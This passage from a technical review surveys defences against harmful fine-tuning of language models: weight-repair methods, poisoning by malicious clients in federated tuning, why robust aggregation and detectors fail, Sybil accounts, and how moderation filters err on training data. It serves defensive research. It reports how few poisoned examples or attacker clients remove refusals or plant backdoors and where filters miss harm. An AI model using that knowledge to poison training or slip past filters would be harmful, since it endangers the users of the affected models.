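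In the summary results, projecting about 11% of Llama-2's layers removed most of the damage and lowered the task score by less than one percentage point. Llama-3 required projecting about 35%. Projecting more layers tended to lower usefulness further.

A provider would not know in advance how much of the data is harmful, which makes it harder to choose how many layers to project. On Llama-2, Hsu and colleagues projected 7 layers when harmful examples equaled 10% of the summaries, 18 at 30%, and 34 at 50%. The repaired models answered between 9% and 12% of harmful requests. The updates themselves are an unreliable guide, since by one measure the update from Alpaca was closer to its projection than the update from the summary data, although Alpaca did much more damage.

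A later test found a weaker effect. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four benign classification and reasoning tasks, which raised the share of harmful answers on two benchmarks from about 35% to 47.5%. Safe LoRA lowered this to 40.6% with almost no loss of accuracy, though it made no difference on one task. They ran Safe LoRA at its default settings for comparison with their own method, so better tuning might have improved its results.

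### Antidote

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, look for the weights that matter most when a model processes harmful text. They run a set of harmful requests and compliant answers, *D*, through the fine-tuned model and give each weight *w*<sub>j</sub> a score:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D} |w_j|\cdot\|X_j\|$$

*X*<sub>j</sub> is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.5 with an average input size of 4 scores 2, while a weight of −1 with an average input size of 1 scores 1. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring fraction α of the weights to zero. Methods for compressing models often use the same score but remove the lowest-scoring weights, whose removal harms the model least.

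The main tests used Llama-2-7B and 5,000 examples, mostly film reviews, with a harmful ratio of 0.2.

| Share of weights removed | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 80.1% |

The harmful score was about 53% when fine-tuning hardly changed the model, so removing 10% of the weights undid a little over half of the damage. Removing 25% instead of 15% barely improved safety and lowered accuracy by 11 points. Performance suffered more on harder tasks. On school mathematics, Antidote lowered the harmful score from 77.8% to 65.3%, but it also reduced accuracy by about a quarter, from 21.9% to 16.1%.

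Most of Antidote's improvement seems to come from deleting large weights of any kind, so it may not be finding specifically harmful ones. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights using benign data instead of harmful data, the average harmful score after repair rose by only 1.1 points. When they used no data and removed the largest weights, the harmful score was 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples.

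Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) also found that the repair was incomplete and reduced task performance. In *Safety at One Shot*, they applied Antidote to a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained to write database queries. The share of harmful answers fell from 15.4% to 10.8%, and the task score fell from 99.4 to 92.5.

### Related repairs

Several variants store a safety correction and add it to the damaged model. Resta adds a safety vector to the weights. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SafetyLock, which works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different words. SafetyLock compares the heads' activity during safe and unsafe answers in the original model, then shifts the most informative heads of the fine-tuned model toward the safe pattern. Finding the shift takes 2 to 10 minutes, but applying it to another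 fine-tuned copy takes less than 0.01 seconds.

During fine-tuning, Panacea learns a change to the weights that raises the loss on harmful answers as much as possible, and applies it at the end. IRR resembles Antidote, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues, but it removes only the unsafe part of the update. Antidote sets the weights it selects to zero, which also erases their values from pre-training.

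### Repair without knowing the cause

These methods act on the finished weights, so a provider doesn't need to know whether the damage came from a poisoned upload, a month of harmless conversations or thousands of votes. Safe LoRA can also repair a fully fine-tuned model by projecting the difference between its weights before and after training.

Antidote's results support this advantage. As the harmful ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.5, its harmful score rose from 61.2% to 64.5%, while Lisa's rose from 60.9% to 72.1%. On school mathematics, increasing the number of passes over the data from 10 to 40 raised Lisa's harmful score from 71.5% to 75.0% but lowered Antidote's from 66.6% to 63.6%. A defense that does not weaken with more training is attractive for a model that trains continually.

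The provider still has to know what kind of behavior to restore. Safe LoRA's reference comes from the original chat training and Antidote's comes from harmful answers, so neither is likely to correct a false news story that users planted through votes. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't test repair after reinforcement learning from user feedback.

### Repair within a temporary update

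With test-time training, a service would have to repair the weights just before answering, while the user waits.

Safe LoRA should be fast enough to run while someone waits for an answer. The alignment matrices never change, so the provider can compute *C* in advance. Hsu and colleagues put adapters on two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. With an inner dimension of 8, projecting all 64 updates takes about 8.6 billion multiplications, which should take a data-center GPU only milliseconds. The stored matrices would occupy about 2 gigabytes. SafetyLock is also fast enough, and it can reuse one correction because every request starts from the same weights. Antidote took about 2.4 minutes per repair, which is far too long.

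The attacks by Antonelli and colleagues used a few purely harmful examples, and Safe LoRA's best result also came after purely harmful training. But Safe LoRA had to project every adapted layer to get that result. If a repair removes nearly the whole update, the service could get the same answer by skipping the training. A repair is useful when it removes the damage and keeps what the student's five chemistry problems taught, and no experiment here measures how often that happens.

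A service could also adjust the input instead of the weights. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) slightly change the numbers that represent a prompt's words until a moderation service rates the answer as safe. This usually took at most two adjustments, but each one requires generating and rating several trial answers. They tested the method on ordinary safety-trained models, so its effect on a model that has just lost its refusals is unknown.

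### Repair before each shared release

A company that updates a shared model can repair each version before releasing it, so users never receive the damaged version if the repair works. Antidote took 2.4 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model. That is less than 1% of Composer's five-hour cycle, although Composer is a much larger model.

The company also has to choose whether to start the next round of training from the repaired or the unrepaired weights. Starting from the unrepaired weights lets hidden damage build up, so each repair has more to remove, while starting from the repaired weights lets the side effects of the repairs build up.

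In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the second option over five rounds. In each round they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 390 harmful examples, then repaired it by training on 950 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The repairs worked well, but each left the model somewhat less safe than the previous repair had, and its general ability declined modestly. The attacks also became less effective with each round. Zhang and colleagues expect the scores to level off eventually.

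They repaired the model by training it, so Safe LoRA might behave differently over many rounds. The closest evidence is the SafeAnchor experiment, where applying Safe LoRA repeatedly slowed the loss of safety across three fields but did not stop it.

Unneeded repairs can also do harm. Most of the fine-tuning methods that Zhang and colleagues tried left Gemma 2's safety largely intact, and some of the repairs they then applied made the model less safe. A company may do better to repair only the versions that fail a safety test, rather than every release.

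Brief retraining is now a strong alternative to editing the weights. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues trained damaged models on a single refusal, repeated ten times. For a Llama 3 model damaged by 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 95.5% to zero. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 98.5% to 16.4%, below the 23.6% measured before the damage. Task scores hardly changed, and the repair took one or two minutes. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples were enough to reverse the damage from training on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

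Refusals that return so easily were probably suppressed rather than erased. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, even starting the damaged model's answer with "I'm sorry" substantially reduced harmful answers. But a model that recovers in two minutes may lose its refusals again in the next update, and neither experiment tested repeated updates. Task scores also would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests, a problem Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found after replaying stored refusals.

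There is less agreement about one-time edits to the weights. According to *Q-realign* (2026), Safe LoRA and similar repairs generally perform poorly under realistic attacks. Its own method repairs a model while compressing it for deployment, which took up to 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

### Periodic repair of a model already in use

If a provider updates a model while people are using it and repairs it only from time to time, users receive answers from damaged versions. Suppose the model serves *r* requests per hour, the provider starts a repair every *T* hours, and each repair takes *d* hours. If damage is equally likely to happen at any moment, the average number of requests served before the repair is finished is

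$$N = r\left(\frac{T}{2} + d\right)$$

The table uses illustrative figures of 200,000 requests per hour and one harmful request in every 10,000, and it leaves out the time the repair takes.

| Time between repairs | Requests served while damaged, average | Longest case | Harmful requests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 5 hours | 500,000 | 1 million | 50 |
| 1 day | 2.4 million | 4.8 million | 240 |
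| 1 week | 16.8 million | 33.6 million | 1,680 |

If the damaged model complied with half of the harmful requests, daily repair would let through about 120 harmful answers per incident. An attacker who knew the schedule could damage the model just after a repair and have the whole day to exploit it. Repairing in 0.01 seconds rather than 40 minutes would make little difference, because most of the exposure comes from the wait between repairs. Gradual damage would do less harm at first, since the model would be nearly intact for part of each interval.

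Repairing the weights also doesn't clean the training data. Users' reactions to the damaged model's answers may already be in the data for the next update, and training on them could bring the damage back.

Personal updates leave the provider with many adapters to repair. SafetyLock takes 0.01 seconds per adapter, so it could correct 10,000 in under two minutes, while Antidote would need about 400 hours of GPU time. A single setting also may not suit every adapter. *TRACE* (2026) finds that existing repairs trade safety against usefulness across users.

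### Aging references and lost lessons

Every repair that relies on an old aligned model assumes that the new model still represents safety in the same way. Some evidence supports this assumption for a single round of fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues examined the attention head that worked best for SafetyLock in Llama 3 8B and found that its pattern for safe and unsafe answers barely changed, even after harmful training.

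*SafeGene* offers broader evidence. Wang, Kou and colleagues built one safety adapter for each type of model and reused it after training on each of four tasks. A short recalibration adjusted only the strength of the correction in each layer. Across five types of model, harmful answers fell from an average of 39.9% to 28.4%, and accuracy did not change. Skipping the recalibration on Qwen2.5-7B raised harmful answers by only 1 to 1.6 percentage points. The method is meant for models that companies update repeatedly with user data, but each test involved one round of training from the same original model.

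Months of updates are harder to handle. The safety-critical directions that SafeAnchor tracked had already shifted after training on three fields. A company's policies may also change, while the difference between an old chat model and its base model still reflects the old policies.

Repairs that use an old reference can also remove legitimate learning. Suppose users teach the two-weight model a new skill through ten updates of (0, 1), at right angles to the safety direction. The total update is (0, 10) and its projection is (0, 0), so Safe LoRA would erase the skill from that layer. Other layers might retain it, which is one reason to project only a few layers. Comparing each version with the last repaired one would put less old learning at risk, but any damage that earlier repairs missed would become part of the reference.

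Repeating a repair with Safe LoRA's exact formula has no further effect on the same update, but the faster formula can shrink the update again each time. If each repair halved the effect of something the model had learned, about 3% of that effect would remain after five repairs. Antidote gives a weight that is already zero a score of zero, so a second repair removes other weights. Three repairs at 10% each could remove up to 30% of the model's weights, unless training restored some of them in between. Removing 25% at once cut accuracy on film reviews from 95% to 80%.

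A provider could update the reference by repeating full safety training on the current model every few months. The new reference would include what users had legitimately taught the model, but also any damage the safety training had missed. Later repairs would then preserve that damage as if it were part of the aligned model.

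## Federated tuning and updates from many clients

A provider that trains on many people's data could also limit the damage when it combines their contributions. Researchers have studied this mainly in federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place.

### How federated tuning works

Suppose ten hospitals want a better medical assistant but cannot share patients' records. In federated instruction tuning, a server sends the same model to all ten, which are its clients. Each client trains a copy for a few steps on its own requests and answers, then returns only the new weights, usually those of a LoRA adapter. The server averages them:

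$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k} p_k\,\theta_k^{t}$$

Here θ<sub>k</sub><sup>t</sup> is client *k*'s weights after round *t*, and *p*<sub>k</sub> is that client's share of the data. The server sends the average back to the clients, and the next round begins.

In federated tuning, the server never receives the clients' data, so it can only evaluate clients by their weights. The setting otherwise resembles a shared update, although the experiments below use fixed datasets instead of a stream of new inputs.

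### Three attackers among ten clients

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that a few clients could make the shared model unsafe. In the experiment, seven of the ten clients had ordinary chatbot conversations, and three had harmful requests with compliant answers. Each client had 500 examples. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each of those trained for ten steps.

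The experiment started from Llama-2-7B without safety training, so the model had to learn to refuse from the honest clients' data. The results therefore show how far attackers can prevent a model from learning to refuse, rather than how quickly they can remove existing refusals.

The table gives harmful scores for two sources of ordinary conversations, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The attackers' data came from BeaverTails.

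| Training | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 33.9% | 56.7% |
| Three attackers, plain average | 74.0% | 87.7% |
| Median | 76.2% | 89.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.7% | 86.0% |
| Krum | 72.1% | 90.6% |
| Further training on existing safety data | 55.8% | 82.5% |
| Further training on data from another model | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| Further training on data the model wrote itself | 27.1% | 42.3% |

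Ye and colleagues also ran the attack with machine-written harmful data. Across the four combinations, the attackers raised the harmful score by 31 to 55 points, and the best of six existing defenses lowered it by at most 5.4. On LMSYS-Chat, helpfulness only fell from 4.19 to 4.14 out of 10, so measuring helpfulness would not have exposed the attack.

The proposed remedy is to train the merged model for another 500 steps on 1,000 generated examples, a mix of alignment data and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Like other repairs after training, it does not require the server to identify the attackers. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, it also lowered the harmful score from 90.6% to 17.9%. When the model generated its own examples, helpfulness on LMSYS-Chat fell to 3.73.

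### Robust aggregation with five clients

Median, trimmed mean and Krum are forms of robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to unusual updates. Suppose four honest clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to a single weight, and an attacker proposes −8. The average is −0.76, so the attacker has reversed the direction of the update. The median is 1.0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values.

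Now suppose the honest clients work on very different tasks and propose −3, 0, 2 and 5. Their average and median are both 1. If the attacker proposes −3, the same as one of the honest clients, the median falls to 0 and the trimmed mean to −0.33. Both are farther from 1 than the plain average, which falls to 0.2.

Krum fails here too. It picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbors (here, two). The totals are 9 for each −3, 13 for 0 and for 2, and 34 for 5, so Krum picks −3. The attack succeeds because the attacker's update matches one honest client's, while the other honest clients' updates differ from one another.

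All three rules also need an honest majority. If three of the five clients propose −8, the median is −8.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyzes the median and the trimmed mean mathematically. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the trimmed mean is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where α is the share of malicious clients, *n* the number of examples per client and *m* the number of clients. Adding clients shrinks the second term but not the first. A chatbot may have millions of users who each supply only a few conversations, so *n* is small, and the attackers' part of the error does not shrink as the product grows. The result also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which a chatbot's users do not.

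### Why the defenses failed on language models

Ye and colleagues argue that training on harmful answers resembles training on ordinary ones, since both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. They compared the updates of six honest and four malicious clients and found no separate clusters. Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

Random selection also made their test unusually hard. When a server randomly picks three clients from seven honest and three malicious ones, attackers make up the majority about 18% of the time. This means that in about 18 of 100 rounds, the median was computed without an honest majority.

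*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using all 15 clients in every round, three of them malicious. It also started from safety-trained models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Phi-3.5-Mini answered after 20 rounds. Before training, it answered 1.3%. The honest clients had medical questions, mathematics questions, or an even split between the two.

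| Aggregation | Medical only | Mathematics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

DnC finds the main direction in which updates differ and removes the clients that stand out along it. ClippedClustering limits the length of each update, groups clients by direction and keeps the larger group. Both methods worked when all the honest clients had medical data but failed when the clients were split between medicine and mathematics. This is probably because the updates then differed mainly by subject, and the attackers ended up on one side of that division along with honest clients. But differences between clients don't fully explain the failures, because DnC also failed on mathematics alone.

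The median failed even with medical data alone. If three of 15 values come from attackers who all push a weight upward, the median becomes the eighth-lowest honest value instead of the midpoint between the sixth and seventh. The shift is small, but it can favor the attackers in every weight and every round.

In a separate test by Li and colleagues, attackers took part only in the early rounds. Several more rounds of ordinary medical training did not restore the refusals. A final stage of safety training restored them, but one model's accuracy fell by up to 3% on medicine and 20% on mathematics.

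### Detectors trained on known attacks

Newer defenses use labeled examples to learn what a harmful update looks like. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first repeated the earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and seven robust aggregation methods. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails data, three attackers among ten clients raised the harmful score from 24.2% to 85.2%, and the best of the seven methods lowered it only to 79.4%. With WildChat, none of the seven did better than plain averaging.

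Their own method trains a simple classifier on updates from data known to be honest or malicious, using only the LoRA weights in the model's first layer. In the most reliable version, each client also trains a "shadow" adapter, which is used only by the classifier and never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags a fraction ρ of a client's training steps, the server multiplies that client's influence by (1 − ρ)<sup>7</sup>. A client with one flagged step out of ten keeps about 48% of its influence, and a client with five keeps less than 1%. If most of the clients in a round look malicious, the server skips the round.

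This lowered the harmful score to 22.9%, slightly below the result without attackers. The score was 24.6% when half the clients were malicious, a level at which the median lacks an honest majority. Malicious updates can therefore be distinguished from benign ones, at least by a classifier trained on labeled examples.

The classifier learned from different examples in the same datasets that supplied the attacks, so these results may not carry over to new kinds of harm. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier needs a known random starting point for each adapter, works poorly on other models, and may become less reliable as training changes the shared model. The shadow adapter reduces this last problem but doubles the memory needed, and the server has to trust clients to train the adapter honestly.

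*Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the data changes. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained Llama 3.1 8B on four subjects in turn: physical safety, privacy, deception and digital security. The table gives the average harmful score on all subjects learned so far.

| Method | After subject 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.7% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 47.4% |
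| Safe-FedLLM, without shadow adapters | 14.7% | 6.5% | 46.9% | 6.4% |
| Safe-FedLLM, with shadow adapters | 51.8% | 4.9% | 16.6% | 4.7% |
| Safe-FCL | 7.7% | 3.4% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

The three detectors finished within 2.4 points of one another but differed much more earlier, and a company serving the model throughout would have exposed users to those larger differences. Without shadow adapters, nearly half the answers were harmful after the third subject.

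Safe-FCL retrains its detector on each new subject, but removes the part of each change that would disturb what the detector learned from earlier ones. SafeAnchor protects refusals with a similar projection. Safe-FCL also multiplies each part of a client's update by

$$g = e^{-\lambda(1-s)D}$$

where *s* is the client's safety score between 0 and 1, *D* measures how far that part departs from past updates, and λ sets the strictness. An unusual update from a trusted client (*s* = 1) passes unchanged. With λ = 1, *s* = 0.5 and *D* = 2, the server keeps about 37% of it. This addresses the weakness in the five-client example, where a rule had to treat being different as being malicious.

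Retraining the detector requires examples of malicious updates for each new subject, which a provider facing a new attack would not have. A detector that Ma and colleagues did not retrain still classified 96.6% of updates correctly on a fifth subject, discrimination and interpersonal harm. They did not test attackers who coordinate or adapt to the detector.

### Harmful data from honest clients

An honest client can still train on bad data that someone else supplied. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tests this by spreading backdoor examples among honest clients. Krum and another filter kept the backdoor's success rate near zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed as that share rose further.

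In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), all ten clients had some poisoned data. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of 16 tests without a defense, and in 12 with Krum, an aggregation rule. ProtegoFed's method examines individual examples instead of whole clients. It lowered the backdoor's success rate to zero in all 16 tests, but it requires most of the data overall to be clean. The tests measured planted responses to trigger phrases, so they show how aggregation fails but not how quickly a model would stop refusing harmful requests.

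In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Their clients trained a small Qwen model on preference data that was 40% harmful, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. A small filter on each client's device lowered this to 25.6% when it discarded flagged examples and to 14.0% when it turned them into examples of refusing. No rule for combining the clients' updates could do the same, because the harmful and useful examples came from the same people.

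### What carries over to a chatbot provider

Unlike a federated server, a company that trains centrally on conversations can read the data, group it by account and compare an account's recent behavior with its history. It also runs the training itself, so if it used Tao and colleagues' detector, it could choose the random starting point and train the shadow adapters honestly. This should remove two of the detector's limitations, although nobody in these experiments tested it on a central service.

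To use robust aggregation, the company would need a separate update for each account, whereas ordinary training mixes many accounts in a batch. An adapter of the size Tao and colleagues used has 3.4 million parameters and takes about 7 megabytes at two bytes each, so updates from 100,000 accounts would take about 680 gigabytes per round. Computing one update per group of accounts would save space, but malicious accounts would then affect a larger share of the updates. If 1% of accounts are malicious and the company forms random groups of 100, about 63% of the groups will contain at least one. Each group would count as a client, so most clients would be affected, although the poisoned data in each would be more dilute than in the backdoor tests.

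Differences between users are a bigger obstacle. *FedLNS* (2026) notes that honest updates to language models can vary substantially, and two subjects were enough to make every method Li and colleagues tried fail. A chatbot's users write in many languages about almost anything. Robust rules could also discard what minorities teach the model. If two of five users want better Faroese and propose a change of 1, while the others propose 0, the median is 0 and the model learns nothing from the two.

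### Limits on each account

A simpler protection is to cap how much any one account can change the model. The company could count only a few examples per account, or shorten any account's update that exceeds a length *C*. If it then averages *N* accounts, an attacker with *m* of them can move the result by at most

$$\frac{m}{N}\,C$$

With 100,000 accounts, an attacker who controls one account can move the average update by at most 0.00001*C*, and one who controls 1,000 can move it by at most 0.01*C*. The larger shift can matter because honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel. If their average has a length of only 0.05*C*, the attack can be a fifth as large as what the model learns from honest accounts in that round.

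The federated experiments offer indirect evidence about such caps. Every client in Ye and colleagues' tests had the same number of examples, which is in effect an equal cap, yet three attackers in ten still did great damage. Tao and colleagues found that two in ten raised the harmful score from 24.2% to 79.2%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one malicious client in 15 caused a substantial increase. A cap therefore helps only if it keeps the attackers' combined share well below these levels, and the tests do not show what share is safe.

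One person can get around a cap by opening many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) demonstrated the problem with one and then two malicious clients attacking a classifier of handwritten digits. Its defense, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar. FoolsGold was among the methods that failed in tests by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, though the attackers in those tests were separate clients with different data rather than copies of one another. On a chatbot, FoolsGold could also reduce the influence of thousands of honest people who complain about the same fault on the same day.

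A company could give new accounts less influence until they have built up a history. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes such a system for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain. It gives a proof sketch that the extra influence from *m* fake identities grows at most in proportion to *m* times the starting weight. If a new account counts for 0.01 of an established one, 1,000 new accounts count for as much as ten established ones. The paper calls the waiting period a weak barrier against patient attackers and recommends further measures such as rate limits.

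Identity checks address the problem more directly by making each extra account hard to obtain. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes them for medical federations, where the participants are identifiable. Consumer chatbots that required them would lose some users who value anonymity. A company could instead train only on paid accounts. At $20 a month each, 1,000 accounts would cost an attacker $20,000 a month. But the company would then learn nothing from free users, who may ask for different things than paying users do.

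Neither caps nor identity checks would help against harm from honest feedback, such as the votes on GPT-4o. Caps also reduce the influence of legitimate heavy users. A programmer who works with a coding assistant all day may supply hundreds of useful examples, and a limit strict enough to stop a small group of attackers would discard most of those examples.

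## Screening user inputs before training on them

A company that trains on its users' conversations can screen them first. Screening each item could remove a heavy user's harmful examples and keep the useful ones, which a per-account cap cannot do.

### Moderation filters and their two errors

A moderation filter is a classifier, often a language model, that reads a request, an answer or both and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. The company picks a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. The filter will miss some harmful text (false negatives) and remove some benign text (false positives). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

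According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, an older filter from *BeaverTails* (2023) missed 7.71% of harmful items and wrongly removed 3.64% of benign ones. If a product collected a million items a day, of which 1,000 were harmful, a filter with these error rates would miss about 77 harmful items and remove about 36,400 benign ones. Only about 2.5% of the items it removed would be harmful.

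With a harmful ratio *p*, a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the harmful share of the flagged items is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

At *p* = 0.001, benign items outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even with a small *f*, most flagged items are benign. On a poisoned upload with 100 harmful examples among 1,000, the same filter would flag about 92 harmful items and 33 benign ones, so 74% of the flagged items would be harmful. Tests on uploads can therefore overstate how well a filter will work on live traffic.

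The filter cuts the harmful share of the remaining data from 0.1% to 0.008%. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. In their experiments, 250 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in every model. At 77 a day, 250 harmful examples would get through the filter in just over three days, although the 250 in the experiments all taught the same trigger.

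### The same comparison with current filters

*TRACE*, a safety benchmark for reasoning models from August 2026, tested 18 filters. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better filters at judging prompts, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, which tracks how signs of harmful intent develop through a model's layers. Its version for Llama 8B wrongly flagged an average of 1.2% of prompts across seven benign benchmarks, but 5.3% of Alpaca's general instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set its filters to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

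The table applies these rates to the same million items. The last three rows assume that the filter catches every harmful item, so the values in their final column are upper limits.

| Filter | Harmful items passed | Benign items removed | Harmful share of flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter from *BeaverTails* | 77 | 36,400 | 2.5% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 96 | 91,000 | 1.0% |
| HERALD, average false-alarm rate | – | 12,000 | At most 7.7% |
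| HERALD, rate on general instructions | – | 52,900 | At most 1.9% |
| Filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | – | 1,000 | At most 50% |

*TRACE* includes prompts written to get past filters, so PolyGuard-8B is not necessarily worse than the older filter. Error rates depend heavily on the test. In *Legilimens* (2024), OpenAI's moderation tool missed 0.8% of the harmful items in a hate speech dataset but flagged 55% of the harmless ones. On a dataset of requests and answers, it missed 87% of the harmful items and flagged none of the harmless ones.

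A company would therefore have to measure the errors on its own traffic, where harmful items are hard to find. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten harmful items. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) addressed the same problem on the social network Bluesky by picking 1,000 unflagged posts that most resembled flagged ones and checking them for harm that the existing system had missed. A company could search its own traffic in the same way.

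### What a false alarm costs

A company can set a much stricter threshold for training on user inputs than for answering them. Blocking a conversation deprives someone of an answer, but if the filter only keeps an item out of the training data, the user notices nothing and the company loses one example in a million. Even losing 9% of the data would hardly matter if the loss were random.

False alarms tend to cluster in certain subjects. HERALD raised none on the programming and school mathematics benchmarks. *BeaverTails* found that OpenAI's tool was oversensitive to safe answers about sexual content, but it missed all the harm in some other categories, including terrorism. A strict filter could therefore leave a model with little to learn from people who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

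The low harmful share also limits what the company can do with flagged items. In the FedDetox experiment, turning flagged items into refusal examples worked better than discarding them, but 40% of the data was harmful. In the million-item example, doing this with the older filter would produce about 39 refusals of benign requests for every refusal of a harmful one. Training on those examples would teach the model to refuse ordinary users. The company could run a second, more careful check on flagged items before turning them into refusals.

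### Filtering while the user waits

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies such a two-stage check. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scores every item. A language model, which takes more compute to run, then examines only the items whose scores fall between two thresholds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks almost as well as a separate filter built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

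Probes are fast enough to screen inputs for temporary updates, since they use activations the model already computes when it processes the request. If the company keeps its updates, however, these activations change, and a probe may slowly become less accurate. Running the probe on a frozen reference model would avoid this but require a second pass over the text.

For a request with five training examples, the service could skip training if the filter flags any of them. If the older filter's errors were independent, five harmful examples would all pass about three times in a million, and the service would skip training on 17% of harmless requests. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If one harmful example gets past the filter because of its wording, four more with similar wording probably will too.

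### Seal's two-level selection

A filter judges what a text says, while training depends on what the text does to the weights. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, rank examples by their effect on safety:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\, z_i^{\text{safe}}\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\, z_j)$$

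The right-hand problem trains a model θ* on the *N* user examples, weighting example *z*<sub>j</sub> by σ<sub>j</sub>. The left-hand problem adjusts ω, which holds one number per example, so that θ* has a low loss on *M* trusted safe examples.

An exact solution would need a full training run for every change in the weights on the user data. Seal instead trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the safe data and the weighted user data, the other on the user data alone. If an example has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 0.5 in the second, it conflicts with the safe data, so Seal lowers its rank. The provider then fine-tunes on the highest-ranked examples. Most of the experiments used a version that needs less compute because it drops the second copy and assumes its loss is zero.

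Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and used Seal to select the top 80% for training. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. On harmful requests, Llama 3 8B won 69.3% of comparisons when trained on Seal's selection and 56.3% when trained on a random 80%. Adding a few safety examples to the full dataset gave a win rate of 64.5%, and combining them with Seal gave 77.3%.

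About 20% of the examples were potentially unsafe, so keeping 80% was close to ideal, but a provider would not know what share to keep. Keeping much less data is safer but makes Seal's ranking less important. In a test on another model that kept only 20%, random selection improved safety as much as Seal did, probably because the model trained so much less. On benign data, Seal's average win rate was only 1.5 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning, while random selection's was 0.8 points above.

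Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, while ordinary fine-tuning took 16. If the time grows in proportion to the data, a million items would take at least 125 hours on the same hardware. The company could spread the work over more machines, but Seal needs the whole dataset before it can rank any items.

### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, combine the ranking and the fine-tuning in a single run. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), presented at the NeurIPS conference, alternates between two updates. It first trains the model on alignment data and weighted user data. It then changes the score *w*<sub>i</sub> of each user example according to the example's loss ℓ<sub>i</sub>:

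$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - c\,\sigma_i\Big(\ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k\Big), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

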